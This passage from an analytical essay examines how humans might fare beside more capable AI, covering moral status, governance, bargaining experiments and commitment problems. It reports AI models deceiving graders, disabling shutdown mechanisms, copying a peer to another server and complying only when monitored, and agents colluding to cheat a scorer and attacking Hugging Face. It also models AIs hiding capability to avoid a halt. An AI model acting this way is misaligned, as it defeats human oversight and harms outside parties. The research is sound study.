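Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve. He still thinks people would be in danger, mainly from what he calls *supreme opportunities*, in which sacrificing someone would bring others a great benefit. At present we may sacrifice a person in a dire emergency but not in a medical experiment, however many patients the results would help. People would keep this protection after post-persons arrived if they have it because they can reason, but would lose it if they have it because they hold the highest status of anyone involved.

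Agar thinks the second explanation more likely, since people already conduct lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. He doesn't expect humans to receive much compensation either. Monkeys may help researchers develop a therapy for Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey before it had treated its human patients. He concludes that we should avoid creating post-persons. Nobody has a duty to bring them into existence, and if they don't exist, they have no needs that could outrank ours.

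How people treat monkeys is weak evidence about what a higher moral status would justify, because some of that treatment may be wrong. The philosopher Thomas Douglas points out in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012) that people often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only as morality allows. Animals might be no worse off there than if people had never existed.

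Douglas adds that creating post-persons could be right even if it did make humans worse off. He imagines a world with all of today's animals and no people, where someone must decide whether to create us. Our arrival would make the animals' lives worse, but many of us would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that creating us would be wrong. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why the same reasoning wouldn't justify creating minds that made our lives worse.

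A higher status could also affect who governs. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that adults exclude children from political decisions and set up institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Beings with much more sophisticated ways of cooperating might have a similar right to introduce arrangements in which ordinary humans could not effectively take part. Hibbard predicted and feared such an exclusion, but on the paper's argument the excluded humans might have no grounds for complaint.

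### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Other minds' interests could outweigh those of humans even if no mind had a higher moral status. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, which gains far more from people's sacrifices than they lose. He objected that always maximising total welfare would require us all to "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Derek Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but we can easily imagine millions of lives.

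Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds might realise both versions. They assume that a suitably designed machine could be conscious. In their terms, a *super-patient* is a being with superhuman moral status, and a *super-beneficiary* is one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They focus mostly on super-beneficiaries because that idea requires only the less controversial assumption that digital minds could matter as much as we do.

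Software is quick to copy and may be cheap to run. In one hypothetical case, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, fitting thousands of years of experience into one year. It might enjoy stronger pleasures too. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers of digital minds would not need to copy that imbalance. They could even build a mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist, though many philosophers would deny that satisfying such a desire makes a life go well.

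*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem not to distinguish a single digital mind that morally outweighs a human from a crowd of digital minds that does so only because of its size. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time can deny that small benefits to a billion digital minds justify letting one human die, but that reply is less helpful when a single digital mind stands to lose a thousand years of happy experience.

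### Dividing the energy

Suppose a human and a digital mind share 100 units of energy. The human gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of energy, and the digital mind gets 9. To maximise total welfare, we would give all 100 units to the digital mind, producing 900 units of welfare, and leave the human with nothing.

Many philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. One way to represent this is to add the square roots of each party's welfare. Raising someone from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the sum, while raising someone from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. By this measure, the best division gives the human 10 units of energy and the digital mind 90. The sum is √10 + √810, or about 31.6, compared with √900 = 30 if the digital mind gets everything. Someone who gave absolute priority to the worse off would instead give the human 90 units and the digital mind 10,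 so that each had a welfare of 90.

If people have property rights, it matters who owns the energy. A human whose generator produces 20 of the 100 units may keep those 20, however much more the digital mind would enjoy them.

The table also shows what happens if there are 99 digital minds instead of one.

| Rule | Human's energy, one digital mind | Human's energy, 99 digital minds |
|---|---|---|
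| Maximise total welfare | 0 | 0 |
| Some priority to the worse off (square roots) | 10 | 0.11 |
| Absolute priority to the worse off | 90 | 8.3 |
| Property rights, human owns 20 | 20 | 20 |

Giving priority to the worse off protects the human quite well against one very happy machine, but her share shrinks with each new copy of the machine. Only property rights are unaffected by copying, and they don't help a human who owns no generator.

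People who lived on public support would be in that position. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, often proposed in case AI takes people's jobs. If digital minds had an equal claim to it and could copy themselves freely, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spent the money where it did the most good, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. Digital minds would also hold nearly all the votes.

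To avoid this, governments would have to favour humans or limit copying. Limits on copying seem easier to defend, since they needn't single out machines. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, we would probably restrict that too. Favouring humans is harder to justify. States favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, but an AI that had worked beside people for years might belong to their community more than a stranger abroad does. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used similar arguments to defend racial oppression.

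### A very small share

Shulman and Bostrom say that, on a simple utilitarian view, people should give everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful, though they don't recommend this. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as the first, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times what humanity has today.

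This looks like an excellent compromise for anyone unsure which moral theory is right. But an AI certain that it should maximise total welfare would have an insatiable goal, like the paperclip maker. It would regard even the 0.01% as a waste, so it could leave people nothing while being entirely sincere about morality.

Shulman and Bostrom think humans could defensibly keep some property and privileges even if this weren't ideal under the best moral theory. They compare this with the widespread view that we may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They consider it harder to ensure that neither side later mistreats the other, especially when digital minds greatly outnumber humans.

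### Kindness without control

Suppose the AI leaves humans their share and treats them well, but could take it all back whenever it liked. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say these people are not free. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. On this view, a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree. He has a reason to flatter his master and keep quiet about the master's wrongdoing. A state can use force without dominating its citizens, but only if they share control over it equally.

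One objection is that what happens to people matters more than who could have done otherwise. Suppose hospitals run by an AI that nobody can overrule would save 900 more lives a year than hospitals under human control. Someone who judges by outcomes would say that insisting on control lets 900 more people die each year to keep a power humans may never need. Rost considers this kind of argument the strongest case for government by AI.

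People who care only about outcomes still have some reason to want control, because the AI might change. If it had a 1% chance each year of turning against people, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years and about a 63% chance within a century. This reason weakens as the AI becomes more reliable, and disappears if the AI is perfectly reliable. The two sides really disagree about that last case, because Pettit's reason for wanting control would still apply.

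Rost's own reply is that people can judge an AI by its results only if they have their own standard and can tell when the AI falls short of it. A superintelligence could influence the statistics people use to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measure what people care about.

Under Pettit's standard, the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, so any AI that people cannot control dominates them, whether it is kind or cruel. This gives people a reason to avoid a permanent capability gap, but little help in choosing between possible AIs if they can't avoid one.

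### Rost's six conditions

Rost draws up six conditions that any AI with governing power should meet. He illustrates each with an existing institution, then applies all six to an imaginary superintelligence with a limited role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. In this scenario, human governments keep all other powers, can legally suspend or dissolve the role, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is trying to do its job, so the failures he finds don't depend on bad intentions.

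| Condition | What people must be able to do | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Assess the reasons for its decisions | Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | See what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Central banks | Weak, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but better technology might help |
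| Non-domination | Contest its decisions effectively | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Confine it to tasks that lower levels of government can't do | EU review by national parliaments | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Carry on if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The sentencing case shows what Rost means by legitimacy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limits. Its maker claimed trade secrecy, so nobody outside the company could inspect how it worked. Rost calls this opacity, which disclosure or better tools could in principle fix. A superintelligence's reasoning might be incomprehensible, meaning people couldn't follow it even with full access.

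Corrigibility worked in the case of the Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who in 458 BC dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. A limited role could also expand. Legislatures might lawfully give the AI more tasks because it had done the earlier ones well. The AI might also exceed its mandate in a crisis, and legislatures might approve the breach afterwards because it had worked.

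Rost's most useful finding is that several safeguards could fail together. A secretive central bank can still be held accountable by a legislature that understands monetary policy. Under a superintelligence, however, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all depend on whether people could evaluate what it was doing. Three checks that each miss an abuse 20% of the time would all miss it only 0.8% of the time if they were independent, but 20% of the time if they relied on the same understanding and failed together.

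### How much a conceptual argument can establish

Rost considers the objection that he rigged the result by applying democratic standards to something he defines as beyond human understanding. He answers that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions. This is only a partial answer, because he tests each institution on a single condition and makes all the judgments himself. Non-domination in particular fails almost by definition, since he assumes an AI that far exceeds the people who are supposed to control it.

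The failure of legitimacy is more open to dispute. People can often check an answer they could never have found. Factoring a 300-digit number may be impossible for us, but anyone with a computer can check the factors by multiplying them. If a superintelligence could give similarly checkable reasons for its decisions, people could assess them without following how it reached them. But decisions about war or taxation are rarely so easy to check, and Rost accepts that his classification would change if the problem turned out to be only opacity.

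He also considers an arrangement inadequate if it fails any one condition, while admitting that existing institutions don't meet all six perfectly. We therefore can't conclude from his results whether people would be worse off under such an AI than under the governments they have now. He considers only a single AI. Several superintelligences with different goals might restrain one another, which could improve resilience and reduce domination, though people would then depend on the balance among them.

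Rost suggests confining any such AI to areas where people can judge the results for themselves. For example, people would know whether it had kept the electricity on, but would find it much harder to tell whether it had taught their children well.

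## How present AI systems treat people and each other

When Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings, people with weaker agents got worse prices and mostly didn't notice, even though the price of a second-hand bicycle seems like something people can judge for themselves.

Experiments with present models can show how a system behaves when it bargains better than the other side or has a chance to favour AI over people, but not how an AI would treat people it had permanently overtaken. Companies train these models to be helpful, people can still retrain them or switch them off, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

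### Worse terms for the weaker side

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle with one another over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget set at one of five levels. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over 50 products. Each pair had up to 30 rounds to reach a deal.

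The table shows what happened when DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, negotiated with three weaker models. It covers the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from the list price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |
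| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% |

Weak buyers paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from itself, while weak sellers took in about 9.5% less on average. The sellers' loss is measured as a share of the price, so their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. For example, someone who buys an item for $80 and sells it for $100 makes $20. If GPT-3.5 sells it for her at 14% less, its average shortfall, she makes about $6.

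Weak agents also made mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B overspent its budget about 12% of the time, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the list price. This resembles the earlier worry that a superintelligence could talk people into ruinous contracts, although here both sides were software and no real money was spent.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude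 Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The deals took effect in only one run, an all-Opus one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If these effects add, an item cost $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, about a quarter of the average price. Opus sold one lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking $60 and letting several agents bid. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35 after haggling. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people with the weaker model couldn't make up for it with tougher instructions.

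Afterwards the employees saw the results of all four runs and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku did. If they had all chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

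The participants were colleagues trading small items with money from their employer, so they had little reason to study the prices. People would presumably pay more attention if an agent were selling their house. But the experiment undermines the idea that the weaker side will at least know when it is losing. Anthropic draws a similar lesson, and adds that it didn't design the study to explore why people failed to notice.

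In both experiments the weaker side could refuse an offer. A Haiku user whose agent turned one down still had her bicycle, whichever model the buyer used, so the difference in outcomes came only from bargaining skill. The results fit Mohseni's claim that bargaining power can hurt people long before AI stops needing them, but they probably understate what people could lose to an AI that could take the bicycle if talks failed.

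### Do models prefer AI to humans?

A model could unintentionally disadvantage people by favouring model-written text. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2024), language models chose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the study's public data, which cover 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, both wrote and judged the texts, seeing every pair in both orders. When GPT-4 had written the product description, the models chose it over the human one 77 to 95% of the time. Human judges chose it 36% of the time, so the models were not just choosing descriptions that people also preferred.

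Laurito and colleagues warn that models that prefer AI-written text could discriminate against humans in general if they made economic decisions. They might buy from the shop with the AI-written catalogue or hire the applicant with the AI-written letter. However, the models were choosing between texts, so a person could get the same advantage by having a model write hers, though she would then need one AI's help to be treated fairly by another.

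Żatuchin wanted to know whether each model also favours its own writing. After allowing for how appealing each writer was and how much each judge liked AI text in general, he found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true figure could be zero. He calculates that the data had an 80% chance of revealing an effect of 3.4 points. (Four models in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues did lean towards passages they had written themselves. But a model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, which might be why it found the passage convincing.)

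Assadi doubted that AIs would see "AIs against humans" as the obvious division. Models' preference for AI-written text does follow that division, since models from rival companies also favored GPT-4's descriptions. But sharing a preference for a style of writing is very different from siding with whoever writes in it.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) infers what language models value from their stated preferences. It concludes that the models have coherent value systems that are more than biases copied from their training data. It also examines exchange rates, meaning how much of one good a model would give up for another. A reliable exchange rate between human lives and the survival of AI systems would be strong evidence about whether a model regards people as equals.

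Such a rate is hard to measure because a model's choice can depend on how the question is laid out. In the 27 runs where Żatuchin could check this, the order of the two texts determined the model's choice in 8% to 84% of comparisons, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose whichever text came first 92% of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 chose the second text about nine times in ten in another.

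Suppose a model answers 60% of questions based on their content and the other 40% based only on the order of the options. When it answers based on content, it chooses to save people over computers 90% of the time. If researchers ask every question in both orders, it will choose people in 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of its answers, so a strong preference will look moderate. A model that always chose the first option would score 50% on every comparison, so it would appear to value one life as much as a thousand. Researchers can correct for order if they record it. Even then, a model's answers to hypothetical questions may not reliably predict what it does when it has a job and the means to carry it out.

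### Protecting one another

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when following their instructions would harm another AI. In one kind of task, a model had to grade another AI's work, and a failing grade meant the other AI would be shut down. The eight models tested included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Nobody asked them to protect the other AI. The only information they had about it was that it existed and how it had behaved in earlier interactions with them.

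All eight models sometimes protected the other AI anyway. They gave misleading information, disabled the shutdown mechanism or tried to copy the other AI to a different server. They did this more often for an AI that had cooperated with them, with the rate reaching 99% in one case, but they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. A model also tried harder to preserve itself when another AI was present.

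These models had made no agreement of the kind the five-step argument starts from, and an AI facing shutdown could not reward anyone. According to the researchers cited in Fortune (2026), the models may have learned from human writing to protect those they empathise with. They may also have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or there may be something resembling solidarity among AIs.

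Which explanation is right matters to humans, because a general aversion to harm would protect us and solidarity among AIs wouldn't. Another team later re-ran the tests on five of the models and found the same overall pattern. For four models, the team also replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose his job for a low score. The models protected the human and the AI to a similar extent. This is evidence against solidarity, though the samples were small and the stakes differed. Being fired is usually less serious than being deleted, so these models may have given the human's interests at least as much weight as the AI's.

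This is encouraging about the models' care for others but not about human control, because the models deceived or overrode the people they were working for to protect a colleague, whether human or AI. Mohseni's monitors have the same weakness, since AI systems that grade other AIs could shield the ones people most need to hear about. It is unclear whether more capable systems would be more or less likely to protect colleagues this way. Among five sizes of one Qwen model, the larger ones tended to do so less, but the decline was uneven.

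Some models in the original study complied when they expected monitoring but protected the other AI when they did not expect it. Researchers who saw only the monitored runs would have overestimated the models' obedience. An invented scenario can also make a model seem less obedient than it is, because a model that recognises the scenario as fiction may be acting out a story about machines that are loyal to each other.

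### An outsider with no say

In July 2026, AI agents harmed a real company during a test. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had received exercises that nobody could solve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

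The agents treated one another with some consideration. They warned newcomers to avoid information that they thought would disqualify them. They also developed norms for sharing equipment, such as marking who was responsible for something and when others should hold off, although these norms sometimes failed and the agents came into conflict. These arrangements did not protect Hugging Face, which had no part in them.

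This looks like a small version of a peer agreement that doesn't protect outsiders. But the agents mostly wanted the same thing, since one good way of cheating would have helped all of them. Most of the activity also came from a single internal model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of it. Copies with a common aim have little need for rewards and punishments to make them cooperate, so we can't infer from the incident whether AIs with conflicting goals would keep peace among themselves and rob everyone else.

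Some agents took risks for the group that could make them fail their own exercise. Others recruited volunteers, looking for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressing them hard. One recruiter argued that an agent that had already ruined its chances would lose nothing by volunteering and could save hundreds. In the interview with Assadi, Filan had wondered whether AIs might exclude anyone who did no useful work. Here the agents were most willing to sacrifice those that could no longer succeed.

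Hugging Face was somewhat like the stranger in a dictator game where the dictator can take money, in that nobody asked for its consent. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that their most common reason for joining was to find out about the scorer. So they seem to have harmed the company for what they could get from it, without any hostility towards it.

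Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. In List's experiment with earned money, only 28% of people took any from the stranger. The two situations differed too much for these figures to show that AI agents are three times as ready as people to take from outsiders. OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, and the 533 came from the small minority that had found the board, which was used mainly for cheating. List's players had a few dollars at stake and no group urging them on.

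The evidence has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it.

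The agents also never became strong enough to make resistance pointless. Hugging Face reports that it cut off their access on July 13, and METR's analysis of the transcripts supports this. A company facing a permanently stronger AI might not be able to cut off its access.

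## Protections that could be fixed before the gap opens

Hugging Face escaped further harm because it could still cut the agents off. While people have that kind of power over AI systems, they could use it to demand terms meant to last after they lose it. But an AI that accepts those terms may have no reason to keep them once it becomes the stronger party. This is the *commitment problem*, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

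### Why a rising power's promises are worth little

Political scientists developed the idea to explain why wars happen even though, as Fearon argued, rational parties can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. In his account, they might still fight because they disagree about who would win, because what they are fighting over is hard to divide, or because they don't trust each other to keep a deal. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that fights over indivisible things also result from a lack of trust, since the two sides could draw lots if each believed the loser would accept the result.

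Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units to share this year and another 100 next year. A war destroys a fifth of the units that are left and gives the winner the rest. Humans would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 160 = 112 units to humans and 0.3 × 160 = 48 to the AI. Both would do better with a peace that gave humans 130 of the 200 units and the AI 70.

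However, the AI can hand over at most 100 units this year, so it would have to give humans the other 30 next year. By then, a war over the remaining 100 units would be worth only 0.1 × 80 = 8 to humans, and the AI would have no reason to give them more than that. Even if it gave up all 100 units this year, humans would end up with 108, which is less than the 112 they expect from fighting. So humans fight, and the war destroys 40 units that the two sides could have shared.

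If humans still had a 15% chance of winning next year, peace would be worth 100 + 12 = 112 to them, and they would have no reason to fight. Powell found that only a large, rapid shift in power can cause this kind of war. He also argued that better information doesn't always help. Britain fought Hitler after becoming more certain of what he wanted, because it then knew it was unwilling to satisfy him. Powell applies his reasoning about power shifts to bargains that themselves change who is stronger, such as the conflict over the Golan Heights during the Six-Day War of 1967. Giving an AI control of chip factories would be such a concession, since the AI could use them to demand more.

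Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects commitment problems to be especially severe between humans and AI because AI capabilities may jump suddenly. He adds that enemies limit wars by agreeing to spare things like civilians and cities, but AI systems may have neither for humans to spare in return. His proposals include capping improvements in AI capabilities and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. In one example, a cap that kept humans' chance of winning at 15% or more would be enough. But Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models don't apply to systems so strong that fighting humans would be like stepping on an ant-hill. A cap could therefore protect humans only by preventing a permanent capability gap, and only if people could enforce it.

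### While humans can still halt

Mohseni adds the commitment problem to his bargaining model in Proposition 5. After a first period, humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep the agreement they have. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again under the new balance of power. Humans halt when they expect the new agreement to be worse for them than the old one. Some of these halts are wasteful, because continuing with a different division would have left both sides better off. If the AI could bind itself in advance to a share for humans, no wasteful halt would occur.

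In his numerical example, κ rises from 2 to 100 between the periods. He solves it for 1,681 combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. Humans halt wastefully in 65% of them when the AI gives human welfare no weight, and in 86% when α is 0.8. The increase looks odd, but a fairly caring AI gives humans all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose. They would need 30% of the resources in the second period to be equally well off, and an AI with all the bargaining power would leave them that much only if α were at least about 0.995. If the AI could bind itself to leave them 30%, humans would lose nothing by continuing, and the AI's own output would rise from 0 to 70. (The percentages depend on the values he chose.)

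A binding promise would therefore be very valuable to both sides. Mohseni thinks people should try to obtain one while they can still call a halt, for two reasons. First, whatever makes the promise binding has to keep working on an AI that may later be clever enough to get around it. Second, the two sides have to bargain over the terms, so humans will get worse terms the longer they wait.

People also need to know when to halt an AI. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators catch 60% of attempts to hide capability, hiding has an expected value of 40, and the AI hides whenever the disadvantages of hiding are smaller than that. Mohseni's Proposition 6 shows that well-meaning AIs would hide their capability too, provided highly capable AIs aren't too common and the AIs value being allowed to continue. People then couldn't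 tell from tests how capable an AI was or whether it was misaligned. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

In the model, humans are one party that can stop everything. In practice, a company that halts may only let a rival go ahead, so people would need to agree among themselves before they could threaten to halt.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

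Agreements are easier to reach while nobody knows who will be strongest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence whichever of them builds it first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them had won, it would gain nothing by agreeing to share.

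Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two countries with an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, where the loser gets 1. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most of what people do.) Both countries value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, since √(10,000 × 1) = 100, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Each country prefers the equal split unless it thinks its chance of winning is above about 92%.

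Humans could in principle make the same kind of deal with an AI that was unsure whether it could take over. If the AI valued resources in this way and thought it had a 10% chance of success, it should accept as little as 2.5 units instead of trying to take over. At a 90% chance, it would want almost 4,000. An AI with an insatiable goal, which valued every unit equally, would want about 1,000 even at 10%. So an early deal could require humans to give up very little, but only if the AI's goals are easy to satisfy.

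The two countries might not keep such a deal. Forethought suggests that they could grow at the same pace, so that neither could ever defeat the other in one move, and answer small violations with small punishments. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept both sides vulnerable by limiting their defences. This method works only if each side can see what the other is doing and neither gets far ahead. A shorter-term agreement with a set date for renegotiation would be easier to sign, but the stronger side would get better terms next time, so both might race to be stronger by then.

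Forethought also considers safeguards that AI might make possible. A country could install AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the treaty, and let the other country inspect those systems. Or the two could jointly build an army controlled by AI systems designed to uphold the treaty. The author is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

These devices could bind a human government that couldn't tamper with them. An enforcer could bind a superintelligence only if it stayed about as capable as the system it policed and remained motivated to enforce the treaty. Mohseni concludes that, in general, a law that still binds after humans lose their leverage needs either another AI to enforce it, in which case that AI's care for humans matters, or a constraint inside the AI it governs, which is a form of alignment.

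### Deciding too early

People who bargain before they understand what is at stake may give too much away. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Many people were struggling with very high inflation and had never owned shares, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Someone who sold a claim on future resources just before AI replaced human work would be worse off than they were, because she couldn't earn the money back.

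Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, letting them commit no more than, say, 10% of their future claims, and allowing courts or an AI arbiter to cancel deals that were clearly foolish from the start. If the other party is a superintelligence, the last safeguard could also let it escape a deal that is good for humans, especially if it is better than they are at persuading the arbiter.

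Making protections permanent also carries risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments made through AI may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene. It gives Red Lobster's endless shrimp offer, which some people blame for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy, as an example of a mistaken commitment. Red Lobster could withdraw its offer, but if people built an enforcer that nobody could override, they could not correct a mistake in its instructions.

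### Paying AIs that cooperate

Humans could also make promises to AIs. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes rewarding AI systems that help people despite having other goals. People would give most of the reward later, when they were much richer and could check which systems had helped. An AI that admitted to being misaligned would receive something immediately, such as computing time in a secure environment.

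Let *C* be the value of the reward to the AI and *T* the value of a takeover by AIs, with no reward worth 0. Let *h* be the probability that humans stay in control even if this AI works against them, and *d* the probability that its working against them makes them lose. It should cooperate when

*hC* > *d*(*T* − *C*).

Suppose *C* = 40 and *T* = 100. A system of modest ability might face *h* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.05. Cooperating then brings 32 in expected reward and gives up 3, so the system cooperates. For a system strong enough to face *h* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.6, cooperating brings 8 and gives up 36, so it doesn't cooperate. If that stronger system were easy to satisfy, with *C* = 90, cooperating would bring 18 and give up 6, so it would cooperate.

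As the capability gap widens, *h* falls towards zero, and so does the value of anything humans can promise. The scheme is most useful with AIs that are too weak to take over but could help or hinder a more capable successor. The proposal also includes giving successive generations different initial goals in training, so that if alignment fails, an AI has less to gain from a takeover by its successor.

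The AI would have to trust people to pay without being able to force them. Once people had won, they might not want to spend anything on paperclips. The proposal gives three reasons to expect payment: many of those who made the promise would still be alive, paying would take very little of their new wealth, and it would be the right thing to do. It also recommends setting money aside now and paying early claims promptly to show good faith. These are reasons for a weaker party to trust a stronger one that is kind and wealthy, and humans would need similar reasons to trust a more powerful AI. The proposal doesn't recommend relying on the scheme, and its rough guess is that the scheme is 100 to 1,000 times less important than alignment.

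### Whether anyone could check an AI's promise

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that a deal with a young AI would fail even if the AI could make a binding commitment. Humans would have to tell that AI apart from one that was lying or was wrong about what it would want as a superintelligence.

The supplement compares humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If she can't tell which kind she is being offered, she should buy only if there is more than an 80% chance that the car works. She can't rely on past sales to estimate that chance, because a clever salesman who notices that she can't tell will offer her the broken cars. Similarly, an AI might keep its word to other superintelligences, which could detect a lie, but break its word to us.

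Humans often keep promises even when cheating would benefit them. The supplement's explanation is that a dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to work out when cheating was safe. It expresses doubt that training would produce the same dislike in an AI. This is a good reason not to expect AIs to keep such promises by default, but developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train for honesty. They would still need to know whether the training had worked and whether its effects would last as the AI changed itself.

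Software offers a way to make promises that others can check. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma after reading the other player's code. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. A program written to cheat FairBot would gain nothing, because FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and so would not cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that reveal verifiable limits on their later actions one at a time and delay fuller commitments until they have learned more.

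FairBot is short enough to reason about, but neural networks are much harder to interpret. The supplement therefore predicts that such methods will help superintelligences trust one another but will be useless to humans. If that is right, these methods would make it easier for AIs to reach agreements that leave us out.

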